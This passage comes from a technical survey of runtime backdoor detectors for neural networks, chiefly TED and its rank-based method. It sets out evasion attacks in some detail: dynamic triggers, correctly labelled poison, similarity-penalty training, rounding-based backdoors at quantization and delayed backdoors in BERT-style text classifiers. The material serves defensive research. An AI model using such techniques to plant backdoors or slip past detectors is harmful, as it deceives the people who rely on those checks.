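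The choice of one-class model also mattered. On one of the digit models, the detection rate was 100% with a flexible curved boundary but 32% with a linear one. NIC used 60% of each dataset to train the detector, far more clean data than the 30 images per class used for Beatrix. Checking an input added 3% to 9% to the running time on small images and 18% to 28% on ImageNet.

### How TED ranks neighbours

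TED, the detector introduced in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also follows an input through the layers, but without training a classifier for each layer. At every layer, it ranks the samples in the clean reference set by their distance from the input and records the rank of the closest sample from the predicted class.

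It uses the order of the neighbours because distances from different layers are hard to compare. A layer with 65,536 activations usually produces larger distances than one with 8,192, even if the input is equally typical in both. TED works as follows:

1. The defender takes m clean images from each of the c classes and stores their activations at every chosen layer. By default these are all the convolutional layers.
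2. The model classifies the new input x, and TED records the predicted class and the activations.
3. At each layer ℓ, TED sorts the c × m reference images by their Euclidean distance from x.
4. It records the rank K_ℓ of the first image in the sorted list whose label matches the prediction.
5. It collects the ranks from all N layers into a vector, [K₁, K₂, …, K_N].
6. An outlier detector compares this vector with those of the reference images. To get their vectors, TED treats each reference image as a new input and looks for its nearest neighbour among the other images of its class.
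7. TED raises an alarm if the outlier score is above a threshold, which the defender sets so that a chosen share of the reference vectors, 5% by default, would exceed it.

An equivalent way to compute the rank is to count. If r is the distance from x to the nearest reference image of the predicted class, then

K_ℓ(x) = 1 + the number of reference images closer to x than r

The lowest possible rank is 1. The highest is (c − 1)m + 1, when every image from every other class is closer.

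### An example with five layers

Suppose a model distinguishes 43 classes of traffic sign and the defender has 20 reference images per class, or 860 in total. A clean speed-limit sign has ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 across five layers. In layer 1, two images from other classes are closer to it than any speed-limit reference image, perhaps because they have a similar background. From layer 2 on, its nearest neighbour is a speed-limit sign.

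A stop sign with the yellow square has ranks 40, 35, 22, 2, 1. In layer 1, 39 images from other classes are closer than the nearest speed-limit sign. They might be all 20 stop signs and 19 other red signs. In layer 3 there are still 21 closer images, but in layer 5 the nearest neighbour is a speed-limit sign.

TED scores these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the clean rank vectors vary most. Let zⱼ be how far a new vector lies from the clean average along direction j, and λⱼ the variance of the clean vectors in that direction. A simple outlier score is

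s = Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ

With all directions included, this score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed on ranks instead of activations. The software library that Mo and colleagues used computes a different sum, which *TED-LaST* describes as weighted distances between the vector and the principal directions. The simple score is enough to illustrate the idea. If the ranks in different layers vary independently, each principal direction corresponds to a single layer. All the numbers below are invented.

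| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean rank | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of clean ranks | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ranks of the clean input | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution to its score | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks of the triggered input | 40 | 35 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to its score | 76.6 | 256 | 400 | 1 | 1 |

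The clean input scores 4.25 and the triggered one about 735. Although the triggered input's rank is lower in layer 3 than in layers 1 and 2, layer 3 contributes more than half of its score because clean ranks vary less there. Layer 5 contributes the same amount to both scores, so a detector that used only the rank in the last layer could not distinguish the two inputs.

In practice, ranks are correlated between layers. A speed-limit sign photographed at night might have high ranks in all the early layers, where darkness affects many activations. If the reference set contains several such pictures, the analysis finds a high-variance direction along which the early ranks rise together, so other night pictures get moderate scores. This prevents some false alarms, but it also makes TED less sensitive to triggered inputs with a similar pattern of ranks.

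Estimating the covariance is much easier here than for a Mahalanobis detector on raw activations. With 17 layers, the covariance matrix of the ranks has only 153 distinct entries, and 200 reference images provide 200 vectors for estimating them.

TED should also flag many of the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model misreads a clean stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image's nearest neighbours are stop signs in the early layers and speed-limit signs in the last ones, much as they would be for a triggered image. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model that Mo and colleagues tested misclassified about 6% of clean images, and TED flagged 5.5% of all clean images, so mistakes could account for many of the false alarms. A defender may not mind these alarms, since the model's answer is wrong anyway.

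### What "topological" means here

In TED, Mo and colleagues use "topological" to refer to neighbourhoods. If we enlarge a ball around the new input's activations until it reaches an image of the predicted class, the rank is the number of reference images the ball then contains. In data analysis, "topological" often refers to persistent homology, which TED doesn't use. Persistent homology tracks the connected pieces and holes in a cloud of points as the distance scale changes.

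Doubling or squaring every distance in a layer leaves the ranks unchanged, which makes ranks from different layers easier to compare. But the ranks still depend on how the defender measures distance. Suppose the new input has activations (0, 0), the nearest speed-limit sign is at (3, 0), and a stop sign is at (0, 2). The stop sign is closer in Euclidean distance, so a prediction of "speed limit" gets rank 2. If we double the scale of the second activation, the stop sign moves to a distance of 4 and the rank falls to 1.

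TED's ranks are not topological in the mathematical sense, because stretching one axis can change them without changing the topology of the space. TED also uses Euclidean distance, which lets the activations with the largest variation dominate, a problem the Mahalanobis distance was meant to solve. Using ranks removes differences in scale between layers, but not between activations within a layer.

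Ranks also don't measure how far away a neighbour is. An input that is far from every clean image still gets rank 1 if the nearest one belongs to the predicted class. *TED++* tries to correct this weakness.

### SSDT, a source-specific attack with dynamic triggers

Mo and colleagues also designed an attack, SSDT (source-specific and dynamic triggers), to challenge detectors that assume triggered and clean inputs are separable in a fixed representation. The attack works only if the picture belongs to the source class and carries the pattern generated for that picture.

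The attacker controls the whole training process and trains the classifier together with the network that generates the triggers. They use four kinds of training example:

- clean pictures with their true labels
- pictures from the source class with their own triggers and the target label
- pictures from other classes with their own triggers and their true labels
- pictures with another picture's trigger and their true labels

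As in TaCT, the classifier has to combine the trigger with the picture's content. This weakens one of the causes of latent separability that Qi and colleagues proposed, a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. A triggered stop sign can then have last-layer activations much closer to those of clean signs. But it is still a stop sign, so its early activations should be close to those of other stop signs, and TED relies on this difference.

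SSDT had an attack success rate of 98.4% to 99.5% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points lower than in models without a backdoor. The backdoored models still correctly classified 89.6% to 97.0% of pictures carrying a trigger made for a different picture, so the triggers were mostly specific to their own pictures.

### Results against SSDT

For MNIST, Mo and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they used PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer network. In the main text, they report giving the detectors 1,000 clean images, but in the appendix they report giving TED 20 per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (200 per dataset) and 1,000 in total for GTSRB.

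Each test used 4,000 inputs. Half were source-class pictures with working triggers, a quarter were ordinary clean pictures, and a quarter were pictures from other classes with triggers that had no effect on them. Every detector's threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary clean pictures, and the measured rates were between 4.1% and 6.0%.

| Detector | Working triggers caught: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Ineffective triggers flagged: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
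|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 4.3% | 46.7% | 62.6% |
| SCAn | 44.0% | 36.5% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 2.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

TED has the best results overall, but its lead over Beatrix depends partly on what counts as a false alarm. Mo and colleagues count an alarm on an ineffective trigger as false, because the model still classifies the picture correctly. On GTSRB this lowers Beatrix's accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 98.6% for TED. If we count only alarms on clean pictures as false, both detectors catch every working trigger on GTSRB, with false alarm rates of 4.1% for Beatrix and 4.6% for TED.

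A defender might want to know about the ineffective triggers too. Ordinary users don't send pictures with attacker-made patterns, so an alarm on one would be evidence that someone is probing a backdoor. TED does better than Beatrix on MNIST and CIFAR-10 whether or not ineffective triggers are counted. It catches all the working triggers on both datasets, while Beatrix misses 17.5% of them on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

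SCAn's results also complicate the claim that SSDT defeats earlier detectors. SCAn uses a single layer and assumes that clean and triggered inputs have different averages. It still detected 99.5% of working triggers on GTSRB, so the attack clearly doesn't remove that difference in every model.

STRIP did no better than chance. In a further test on MNIST, Mo and colleagues gave it an advantage by blending each incoming picture only with pictures from the source class, which a real defender would not know. STRIP still failed, as it does against other dynamic triggers.

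### Results against other attacks

On the earlier dynamic-trigger attack that Beatrix was designed to detect, TED caught fewer triggered inputs than Beatrix (91.6% versus 99.0% on CIFAR-10, and 98.0% versus 99.8% on GTSRB), but its precision was higher on both datasets. If half of the inputs carried triggers, the precision figures imply false positive rates on CIFAR-10 of about 0.6% for TED and 4.8% for Beatrix. A stricter threshold may therefore explain why TED missed more triggered inputs.

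TED and SCAn performed about equally well against TaCT. At a true positive rate of 95%, TED's false positive rate was 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB, while SCAn's was 0.47% and 0.32%. At a true positive rate of 99%, SCAn was more clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 0.48% to TED's 2.00%. But SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it works reliably, while TED can flag the first one.

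In the composite attack, where the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, TED caught 94.7% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.985. Beatrix caught 92.1%, with an AUROC of 0.969.

The results for Beatrix and SCAn in these three comparisons match those their developers published. Mo and colleagues probably copied them instead of running all the detectors on the same backdoored models. Small differences between the detectors' results may therefore come from the models. The SSDT comparison doesn't have this problem.

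Mo and colleagues also tried several attacks designed to evade TED, with little success, although later ones in *TED-LaST* did better.

### Which layers to read

TED's result against the composite attack depended heavily on the choice of layers. On a four-layer network, its AUROC was 0.742 when it used the default layers, which are the convolutional ones. Adding the outputs of the non-linear functions after those layers raised it to 0.947, and adding the fully connected layers raised it to 0.985. On PreAct-ResNet18, the same additions raised it from 0.949 to 0.985. Against SSDT on that network, the AUROC was 0.995 with or without them.

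Mo and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers in shallow networks extract less distinctive features, and recommend reading every layer of such networks. Since a defender doesn't know the attack in advance, reading every layer seems safer for deeper networks too, if there is enough memory.

TED doesn't always need many layers. On a digit classifier with only two fully connected layers, it caught 99.5% of inputs with TaCT triggers and raised no false alarms on clean images. When Mo and colleagues used only a random quarter, half or three-quarters of the convolutional layers in PreAct-ResNet18, accuracy against SSDT mostly stayed above 90%. Neighbouring layers probably produce similar ranks, so leaving some out loses little information.

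### Larger images and text

Mo and colleagues then tested SSDT on two datasets with larger or more varied pictures, using a VGG16 network and 200 clean images per class. TED's AUROC was 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet, but 0.930 on PubFig, which has faces of 83 public figures. Faces may be harder because pictures of different people share most of their features, so a triggered face's real class is closer to the target class. If that is right, TED should also be worse at detecting a trigger that changes a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign than one that changes a stop sign.

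In another ImageNet test, they trained TED on 200 images from ten classes and tested it on ten different classes. It caught 93.5% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 3.5%. TED can't compute a rank without reference images of the predicted class, so presumably only the outlier detector was trained on the original ten classes. The result suggests that normal rank patterns are similar across classes, at least on this dataset.

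The text tests used BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic posts on Twitter. The attacker had made one word a trigger by changing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. At the embedding, self-attention and dense layers, TED recorded the ranks of several nearest neighbours from the predicted class instead of one. Using several makes sense when there are only two classes, because about half of the reference texts belong to the predicted class, so the nearest one will usually have a low rank.

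TED caught 92.1% of triggered posts in one version of the attack and 94.5% in the other, but it also flagged 21% and 19% of clean posts. DAN, a detector designed for text, caught similar shares of triggered posts and flagged 30% and 21% of clean ones. STRIP flagged 66% and 49% of clean posts. Even with TED, which had the lowest false positive rates of the three, a site that received 10,000 clean posts a day would still get about 2,000 false alarms.

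### Models without a backdoor

A threshold that rejects 5% of the reference images will reject roughly 5% of the inputs to a clean model. Mo and colleagues tried lower rejection rates, down to 1%, and TED still detected at least 92.5% of triggered inputs under SSDT on all three datasets.

They also tested a rule that flags an input only when its score is more than four standard deviations above the clean average. On CIFAR-10, the rule caught 92.4% of triggered inputs on a backdoored model and flagged 0.7% of inputs on a model without a backdoor. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 0.003% of clean inputs would exceed that limit, so the real distribution has a much longer tail.

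### Memory and computing time

Mo and colleagues expect TED to be more efficient than Beatrix, SCAn and STRIP because its features are simple, but they give no running times. The simplicity is also misleading, because TED has to keep the activations of its reference images and compare every new input with all of them at every layer. Beatrix can discard its reference activations once it has computed the normal ranges.

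In PreAct-ResNet18, the 17 main convolutional layers produce 557,056 activations for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Storing these activations for 1,000 reference images takes about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Computing the distances for one new input takes about 557 million multiplications, roughly as many as the network needs to classify the image, so TED about doubles the arithmetic per input. A graphics card with the stored activations in memory could still finish in milliseconds.

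Both requirements grow in proportion to the size of the reference set and the number of activations. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 produce about 13.5 million activations for a 224 by 224 pixel image, its usual input size. Storing them for 20,000 reference images (200 for each of 100 classes) would take about 1.1 terabytes.

The defender can save memory by using fewer reference images, but *TED++* reports an AUROC below 0.7 for TED on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 reference images. Averaging each channel over the picture, as Lee and colleagues do, would reduce the storage for VGG16 to about 340 megabytes, but it would also change the distances and therefore the ranks.

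## Attacks that make triggered activations resemble clean ones

All the detectors described so far work only if triggered inputs produce activations that are rare among clean inputs of the predicted class. How far an attacker can prevent this depends on what they control. An attacker who trains the model can adjust the activations directly, but one who can only add pictures to the training set has to influence them through the triggers and labels on those pictures.

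### Correctly labelled trigger samples

Ordinary poisoning tends to teach the model a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Qi and colleagues weaken that signal by adding training pictures that carry the trigger but keep their true label. TaCT also adds such pictures but takes them from a few chosen classes, while Qi and colleagues pick theirs at random from all classes.

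A model that answered "speed limit" whenever it found a yellow square would get these extra pictures wrong, so training discourages that rule. Combining the square with the type of sign doesn't work either, because some stop signs with a square are labeled "speed limit" and others are labeled "stop". To fit both groups, the model has to use the trigger together with incidental details of individual pictures. Qi and colleagues therefore expect the activations of poisoned samples to mix trigger and ordinary content more evenly.

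Giving some triggered training pictures their correct labels weakens the backdoor. Qi and colleagues make up for part of the loss by using weaker triggers in the training data than in the attack. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the shape and lettering of a stop sign add 5 points to the score for "stop", and a faint square in the training pictures adds about 5 points to "speed limit". Small details can then tip each picture either way, which lets the model fit both the correct labels and the attacker's. In the attack, the square is at full strength and adds 10 points, so "speed limit" wins on nearly every stop sign.

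The training triggers also vary from image to image, which should scatter the poisoned samples and make them less likely to form the compact group that clustering methods detect.

### What the training-set filters caught

Qi and colleagues used these principles to build two attacks. Adap-Blend adapts Blend, an existing attack whose trigger is a faint second image laid over the whole picture. Adap-Patch uses several small patches. The team tested both on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, using 150 poisoned samples (0.3% of the training set) plus the correctly labelled trigger samples.

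The last four columns of the table give the share of poisoned samples each filter removed. "Patches only" uses the same triggers as Adap-Patch but leaves out the correctly labelled trigger samples.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 91.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 91.6% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
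| Patches only | 100% | 91.5% | 62.7% | 0% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 91.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The change was clearest for SPECTRE, which removed almost all of the ordinary attacks' poisoned samples but almost none of the adaptive attacks'. After Qi and colleagues retrained the model on the data SPECTRE had filtered, Blend worked on only 5.7% of triggered images, while Adap-Blend still worked on 69.0% and Adap-Patch on 94.8%. Clean accuracy was at most half a point below the 92.0% of a model trained without poison, so the victim would not have noticed the attack from it.

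We can learn little about the adaptive attacks from the zeros for activation clustering, because it missed the ordinary versions too. The same is true of SCAn on Blend. These methods were already performing poorly with so few poisoned samples.

Spectral signatures still did better than chance in these tests, removing about 4.5% of clean images and two to three times that share of poisoned ones. Qi and colleagues also found some separation between the two groups when they used the true labels to fit the best straight boundary, though the groups lay much closer together than under ordinary attacks. A defender without labelled examples of the attack can't fit that boundary.

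### What evasion costs an attacker who can only poison data

An ablation on Adap-Blend separates the effects of the two techniques. Each version used 150 poisoned samples.

| Version | Attack success rate | Poisoned samples SPECTRE removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, neither technique | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weaker, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
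| Correctly labelled trigger samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The correctly labelled samples do more to hide the poison, but they cut the attack success rate by 37 points. Also using weaker and varied triggers in training recovers about 24 of those points and makes detection harder. The attack success rate still fell steadily from 89.0% to 56.5% as Qi and colleagues raised the number of correctly labelled samples used for regularization from zero to 450.

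Adap-Blend also does worse with too few or too many poisoned samples. With only 50, it worked on 18.1% of triggered images. With 1,000, the filters began to find the poisoned samples again, presumably because the trigger appears so often that the model learns a strong signal for it anyway. Using fewer poisoned samples isn't enough on its own to evade SPECTRE, which removed 84.0% of them when ordinary Blend used only 50.

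TaCT gives some evidence that the random choice of labels is important. Qi and colleagues ran TaCT with as few as 50 poisoned samples, and also with the varied patches from Adap-Patch. SPECTRE removed at least 90% of the poisoned samples every time. TaCT's labels follow a rule, since the trigger changes the answer for only one class. A network can learn that rule without relying on the details of individual pictures, which may be why the poisoned samples remain a recognisable group.

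Results on other networks and datasets are more mixed:

- On VGG-16, a different network design, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the poisoned samples from Adap-Blend and 53.3% from Adap-Patch. Adap-Patch's attack success rate also fell to 63.6%.
- On GTSRB, spectral signatures removed 74.4% of the poisoned samples from Adap-Patch, though at the cost of a quarter of the clean images.
- SPECTRE removed none of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples on GTSRB, but it also removed none from ordinary Blend, TaCT or a dynamic attack. It only removes samples from the one class it finds most suspicious, so it may have picked the wrong class each time.
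- On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample from Blend and none from Adap-Blend. The attack success rate was 93.1% for Blend and 60.8% for Adap-Blend.

### Why a failed filter doesn't settle the runtime case

All four filters look for poisoned samples in a training set, where the triggers are deliberately weak. A runtime detector has to catch inputs with the full-strength trigger. In the invented example above, the faint square added 5 points and the full-strength one added 10, so a triggered input could lie much further from clean speed-limit signs than any poisoned training sample did.

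In Qi and colleagues' tests, STRIP, which reads a model's outputs and not its activations, found 21.3% of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples when used to clean the training set, but caught 99.9% of triggered inputs when used to check inputs to the finished model. It removed 10.6% of clean samples in the first role and had a false positive rate of 10% in the second. STRIP did poorly against Adap-Blend in both roles, finding 0.7% of the poisoned samples and 7.4% of the triggered inputs, which is worse than flagging inputs at random, but it did little better on ordinary Blend.

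The attacker can also use a weaker trigger at runtime. Qi and colleagues tested four choices of trigger on the Adap-Patch model, again with STRIP set to flag 10% of clean inputs.

| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs STRIP caught | Inputs that could both succeed and pass |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% | at most 1.0% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5% to 30.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7% to 59.7% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3% to 25.6% |

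The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming both rates cover the same inputs. It gives a range because the published figures don't show whether STRIP caught mainly the inputs on which the attack worked. The trigger that works most often is nearly useless against STRIP, and an attacker facing STRIP does better with one that works less often.

A similar compromise might work against detectors that read activations, but these experiments didn't include Beatrix or TED. The closest evidence covered so far comes from the dynamic-trigger attack, which also trains on correctly labelled trigger samples. Beatrix still caught nearly all of its triggered inputs, so correctly labelled samples alone don't defeat a runtime detector. But the dynamic attack doesn't use weaker triggers in training, so this result isn't a test of Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch.

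### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the model can add a term to the training objective that rewards triggered activations for resembling clean ones, as Tan and Shokri (2019) did in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. They tested the attack on two network architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger.

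On ordinary backdoored models, spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned samples in the training set. On the models trained for similarity, the method left 47% to 69%, and after retraining the backdoor still worked on 90% to 97% of triggered images. Activation clustering also got worse. Tan and Shokri used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random split, to measure how well the method's two groups matched the clean and poisoned samples. The index was at least 0.979 on the ordinary models. With similarity training it fell to nearly 0 for VGG on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.642 for VGG on GTSRB.

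So the activations were not equally well matched in every model, and the spectral results also suggest this. On GTSRB, poisoned samples made up 46% of the target class, and the method removes 1.5 times that share, or 69% of the class. If clean and poisoned samples had the same score distribution, about 31% of the poisoned ones should have been left. Instead, 54% to 68% were left, so the poisoned samples tended to score *lower* than the clean ones. The attack had reversed the difference that the filter uses without removing it. For VGG on CIFAR-10, 46.9% of the poisoned samples were left, much closer to the 53.5% expected from random removal. That model also trained on the combined objective for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the other three.

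A defender who has the training set can get around this attack by training a new model in the ordinary way and using its activations to filter the data. The filters failed because they used activations from the attacker's model, whereas the same data produced well-separated activations in a model with ordinary training. A firm that bought only the finished traffic-sign model can't train a new one this way, so the attack is arguably a greater threat to runtime detectors than to the filters Tan and Shokri tested.

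The attack's training objective applies only to the last layer before the final classification step, so the trigger might still be detectable in earlier layers. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make triggered activations match clean ones in every layer the defender might read.

Triggered activations that resemble clean ones by one measure may still differ by another, as Beatrix's success against BadEncoder suggests. Beatrix faces a harder test when an attacker targets the features it uses.

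### Beatrix against an attacker who knows it

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix against an attacker who controls training and knows how Beatrix works. They added a penalty to the training objective of the dynamic attack. The penalty grows with the difference between the Gram matrices of triggered pictures and those of clean pictures from the target class. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the model's ordinary task.

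They tested the online detector on 500 clean images from the target class and 500 triggered images from other classes.

| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| Attack success rate | 98.1% | 96.2% | 94.6% | 85.1% |
| Caught at 5% false positives | 97.6% | 94.3% | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 87.2% | 76.6% | 51.7% | 14.0% |
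| **GTSRB** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 98.5% | 98.1% | 93.8% | 79.7% |
| Attack success rate | 97.5% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Caught at 5% false positives | 99.8% | 98.6% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 98.8% | 96.6% | 93.6% | 81.0% |

At λ = 5 both models were useless, with a clean accuracy of 10.0% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, and 4.7% on GTSRB.

As λ rose from 0.05 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 87.2% to 51.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. On GTSRB, the true positive rate fell by about two points at a 5% false positive rate and about five points at 1%. Ma and colleagues write that the true positive rate "slightly decreases" over this range, which is a fair description of the GTSRB results but not of the CIFAR-10 results.

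On CIFAR-10, with Beatrix set to a false positive rate of 1%, between 11% and 13% of triggered inputs both fooled the model and escaped detection at λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.5, between 43% and 48% did. These ranges come from combining the attack success rate with the share of triggered inputs that Beatrix missed. Raising λ slightly reduced accuracy and attack success, but gave the attacker about four times as many undetected successes.

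Ma and colleagues say that Beatrix is "no longer effective" on CIFAR-10 at λ = 1, but that the model's performance also drops significantly. A clean accuracy of 69.5% would put off most buyers. But a buyer might well accept the 89.8% at λ = 0.5, especially without a similar model for comparison. The dynamic attack without the penalty had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, so adding the penalty at that setting lowered accuracy by about four points. On GTSRB the loss was larger, at 5.4 points, and the penalty did much less to help the attack evade detection.

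The paper doesn't explain why the datasets differ so much. It may be because traffic signs of the same class look more alike than two pictures of birds do. Clean Gram features would then vary less, so Beatrix's normal ranges would be narrower and harder for a triggered input to fall within.

A false positive rate of 1% on 500 clean images means five false alarms, so the threshold depends on only a few images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. This makes the individual figures less certain, but not the trend, because detection on CIFAR-10 also fell at every step when the false positive rate was 5%.

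Much of the difference between triggered and clean inputs remained after the attack. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 83.3% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, so the total variation distance between the two distributions was still at least 0.78, ignoring sampling error. A detector with a different score might have caught more. The penalty compares triggered pictures with clean ones on average, so it is smallest when the Gram features of triggered pictures lie exactly at the clean average. Few real pictures lie that close to the average in thousands of features at once. Beatrix gives an input exactly at the average a score of 0, but a detector that also flagged inputs too close to the average might catch it.

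A stronger attack might also exist. The penalty measures differences between Gram matrices, whereas Beatrix scores only how far each entry falls outside its normal range. An attack that targeted the score directly could ignore differences within that range and might lose less accuracy. The results in the table are therefore best read as a lower limit on what an attacker with this much control can achieve.

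### Backdoors added after training

An attacker who can tamper with a model after training doesn't need access to the training data or the training process. One chance to do so is during quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a phone or other small device. Each weight is limited to a few permitted values, and the software normally rounds it to the nearest one. Firms often use outside services or open-source tools for this step.

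Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that malicious quantization software can plant a backdoor in a model that had none, just by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the trigger sent only 2.1% of images to the target class before four-bit quantization and 87.8% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images was 91.4%, compared with 91.6% after quantization without the attack. On VGG-16, the attack success rate was 99.9%.

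With eight bits, the permitted values are closer together, so rounding changes each weight less, which limits the attacker. The attack success rate fell to 35.1% on ResNet-18 and 61.3% on VGG-16. But it remained at 99.2% on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, and clean accuracy there was only 0.3 points lower than after quantization without the attack.

Chen and colleagues chose TED to represent detectors that check individual inputs, and report that it had a low detection rate. They attribute this to such detectors needing normal and malicious inputs to have separable features. A more specific reason may be that the attack alters weights in every layer and lets the trigger's effect build up gradually, which would produce less unusual ranks than an abrupt move to the target class. Coarse rounding might also make the ranks of clean inputs more variable, which would hide the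 trigger even if its own ranks were unchanged. Telling these explanations apart would require TED's results on a normally quantized model with an ordinary backdoor.

Neural Cleanse, which inspects a model by reconstructing possible triggers, still flagged the backdoor's target class in seven of nine quantized models. After Chen and colleagues adapted their triggers to evade this defence, it flagged none of the nine. A firm that still has its original model could also detect the backdoor by running some inputs through both versions, because the original would classify a triggered stop sign correctly and the quantized copy would not. An occasional check takes little compute, but checking every input would defeat the purpose of quantization.

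In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the files of text classifiers so that each classifier counts how many times a trigger word has appeared and answers normally until the count reaches a set limit. After that, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean text stayed above 94%.

During the quiet phase, a runtime detector has no wrong answers to catch, so finding nothing in that phase reveals little about how it will perform later. Once the attack begins, detection may be easier than for the other attacks in this section. Ding and colleagues change the model's answer by adding a bias to the final class scores. If the earlier activations are unchanged, a triggered text will have the activations of its true class but the predicted label of another. A detector that compares inputs with clean examples of the predicted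 class is well suited to finding that mismatch.

### Equal entropy doesn't make two distributions equal

Triggered and clean activations can have about the same entropy and still be distinguishable, because entropy measures only how uncertain or spread out a distribution is. Similar entropy therefore doesn't show that an attack will evade every detector that reads the activations.

For an activation with a few possible levels, the entropy is

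H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of level i. The formula uses only the list of probabilities and ignores which level each one belongs to. Take the clean speed-limit signs from the earlier example and suppose that triggered inputs have the same four probabilities in reverse order.

| Activation | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 10% |
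| High | 10% | 25% |
| Very high | 5% | 60% |

Both distributions have an entropy of 1.49 bits, but the total variation distance between them is 0.70. A detector that flags "high" and "very high" catches 85% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags only 15% of clean ones.

The same thing happens with continuous activations. The entropy of a normal distribution in d dimensions is

h = ½ ln((2πe)ᵈ det Σ)

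which depends on the covariance matrix Σ but not on the average. Two normal distributions with the same covariance have exactly the same entropy even if their averages are ten standard deviations apart and they hardly ever overlap. This happens to be the situation SCAn assumes. If equal entropy made detection impossible, SCAn could never work on the data it was designed for.

The reverse inference is valid. Identical distributions have identical entropy, so a difference in entropy proves that the distributions differ. To show that an attack is hard to detect, one has to compare the distributions with each other, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

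D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the same level under the two distributions, so the order matters. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

The divergence in the table is about 1.50, far above the value of 0 for identical distributions. It would have to be at most 0.005 to guarantee that no detector's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than five percentage points.

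## Class-specific and distance-limited versions of the layer-by-layer test

TED caught every working trigger in the SSDT tests, but its design has two faults. It uses one outlier model for the rank vectors of all classes, so a rank that is very unusual for one class can pass because it is ordinary for another. Ranks also record only the order of the neighbours, so an input can get the best possible rank even if its nearest clean neighbour is far away. TED-LaST (June 2025) addresses the first fault, and TED++ (October 2025) the second.

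Xiaoxing Mo, TED's first author, also worked on TED-LaST, and Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo worked on both TED and TED++. The TED-LaST and TED++ papers therefore compare TED with improvements that some of its own developers helped make.

### Separate outlier models for each class

In the earlier five-layer example, clean speed-limit signs had an average rank of 2 in layer 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose warning signs have an average rank of 20 in this layer, with a standard deviation of 10. If the reference set contains equal numbers of each, the pooled ranks have an average of 11 and a standard deviation of about 11.5.

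The stop sign with the yellow square had rank 22 in that layer. This is 20 standard deviations above the average for speed-limit signs alone, which adds 400 to the outlier score. It is less than one standard deviation above the average of the pooled ranks, which adds only 0.9. Including the warning signs in the pool has hidden the trigger, although the model never predicted "warning".

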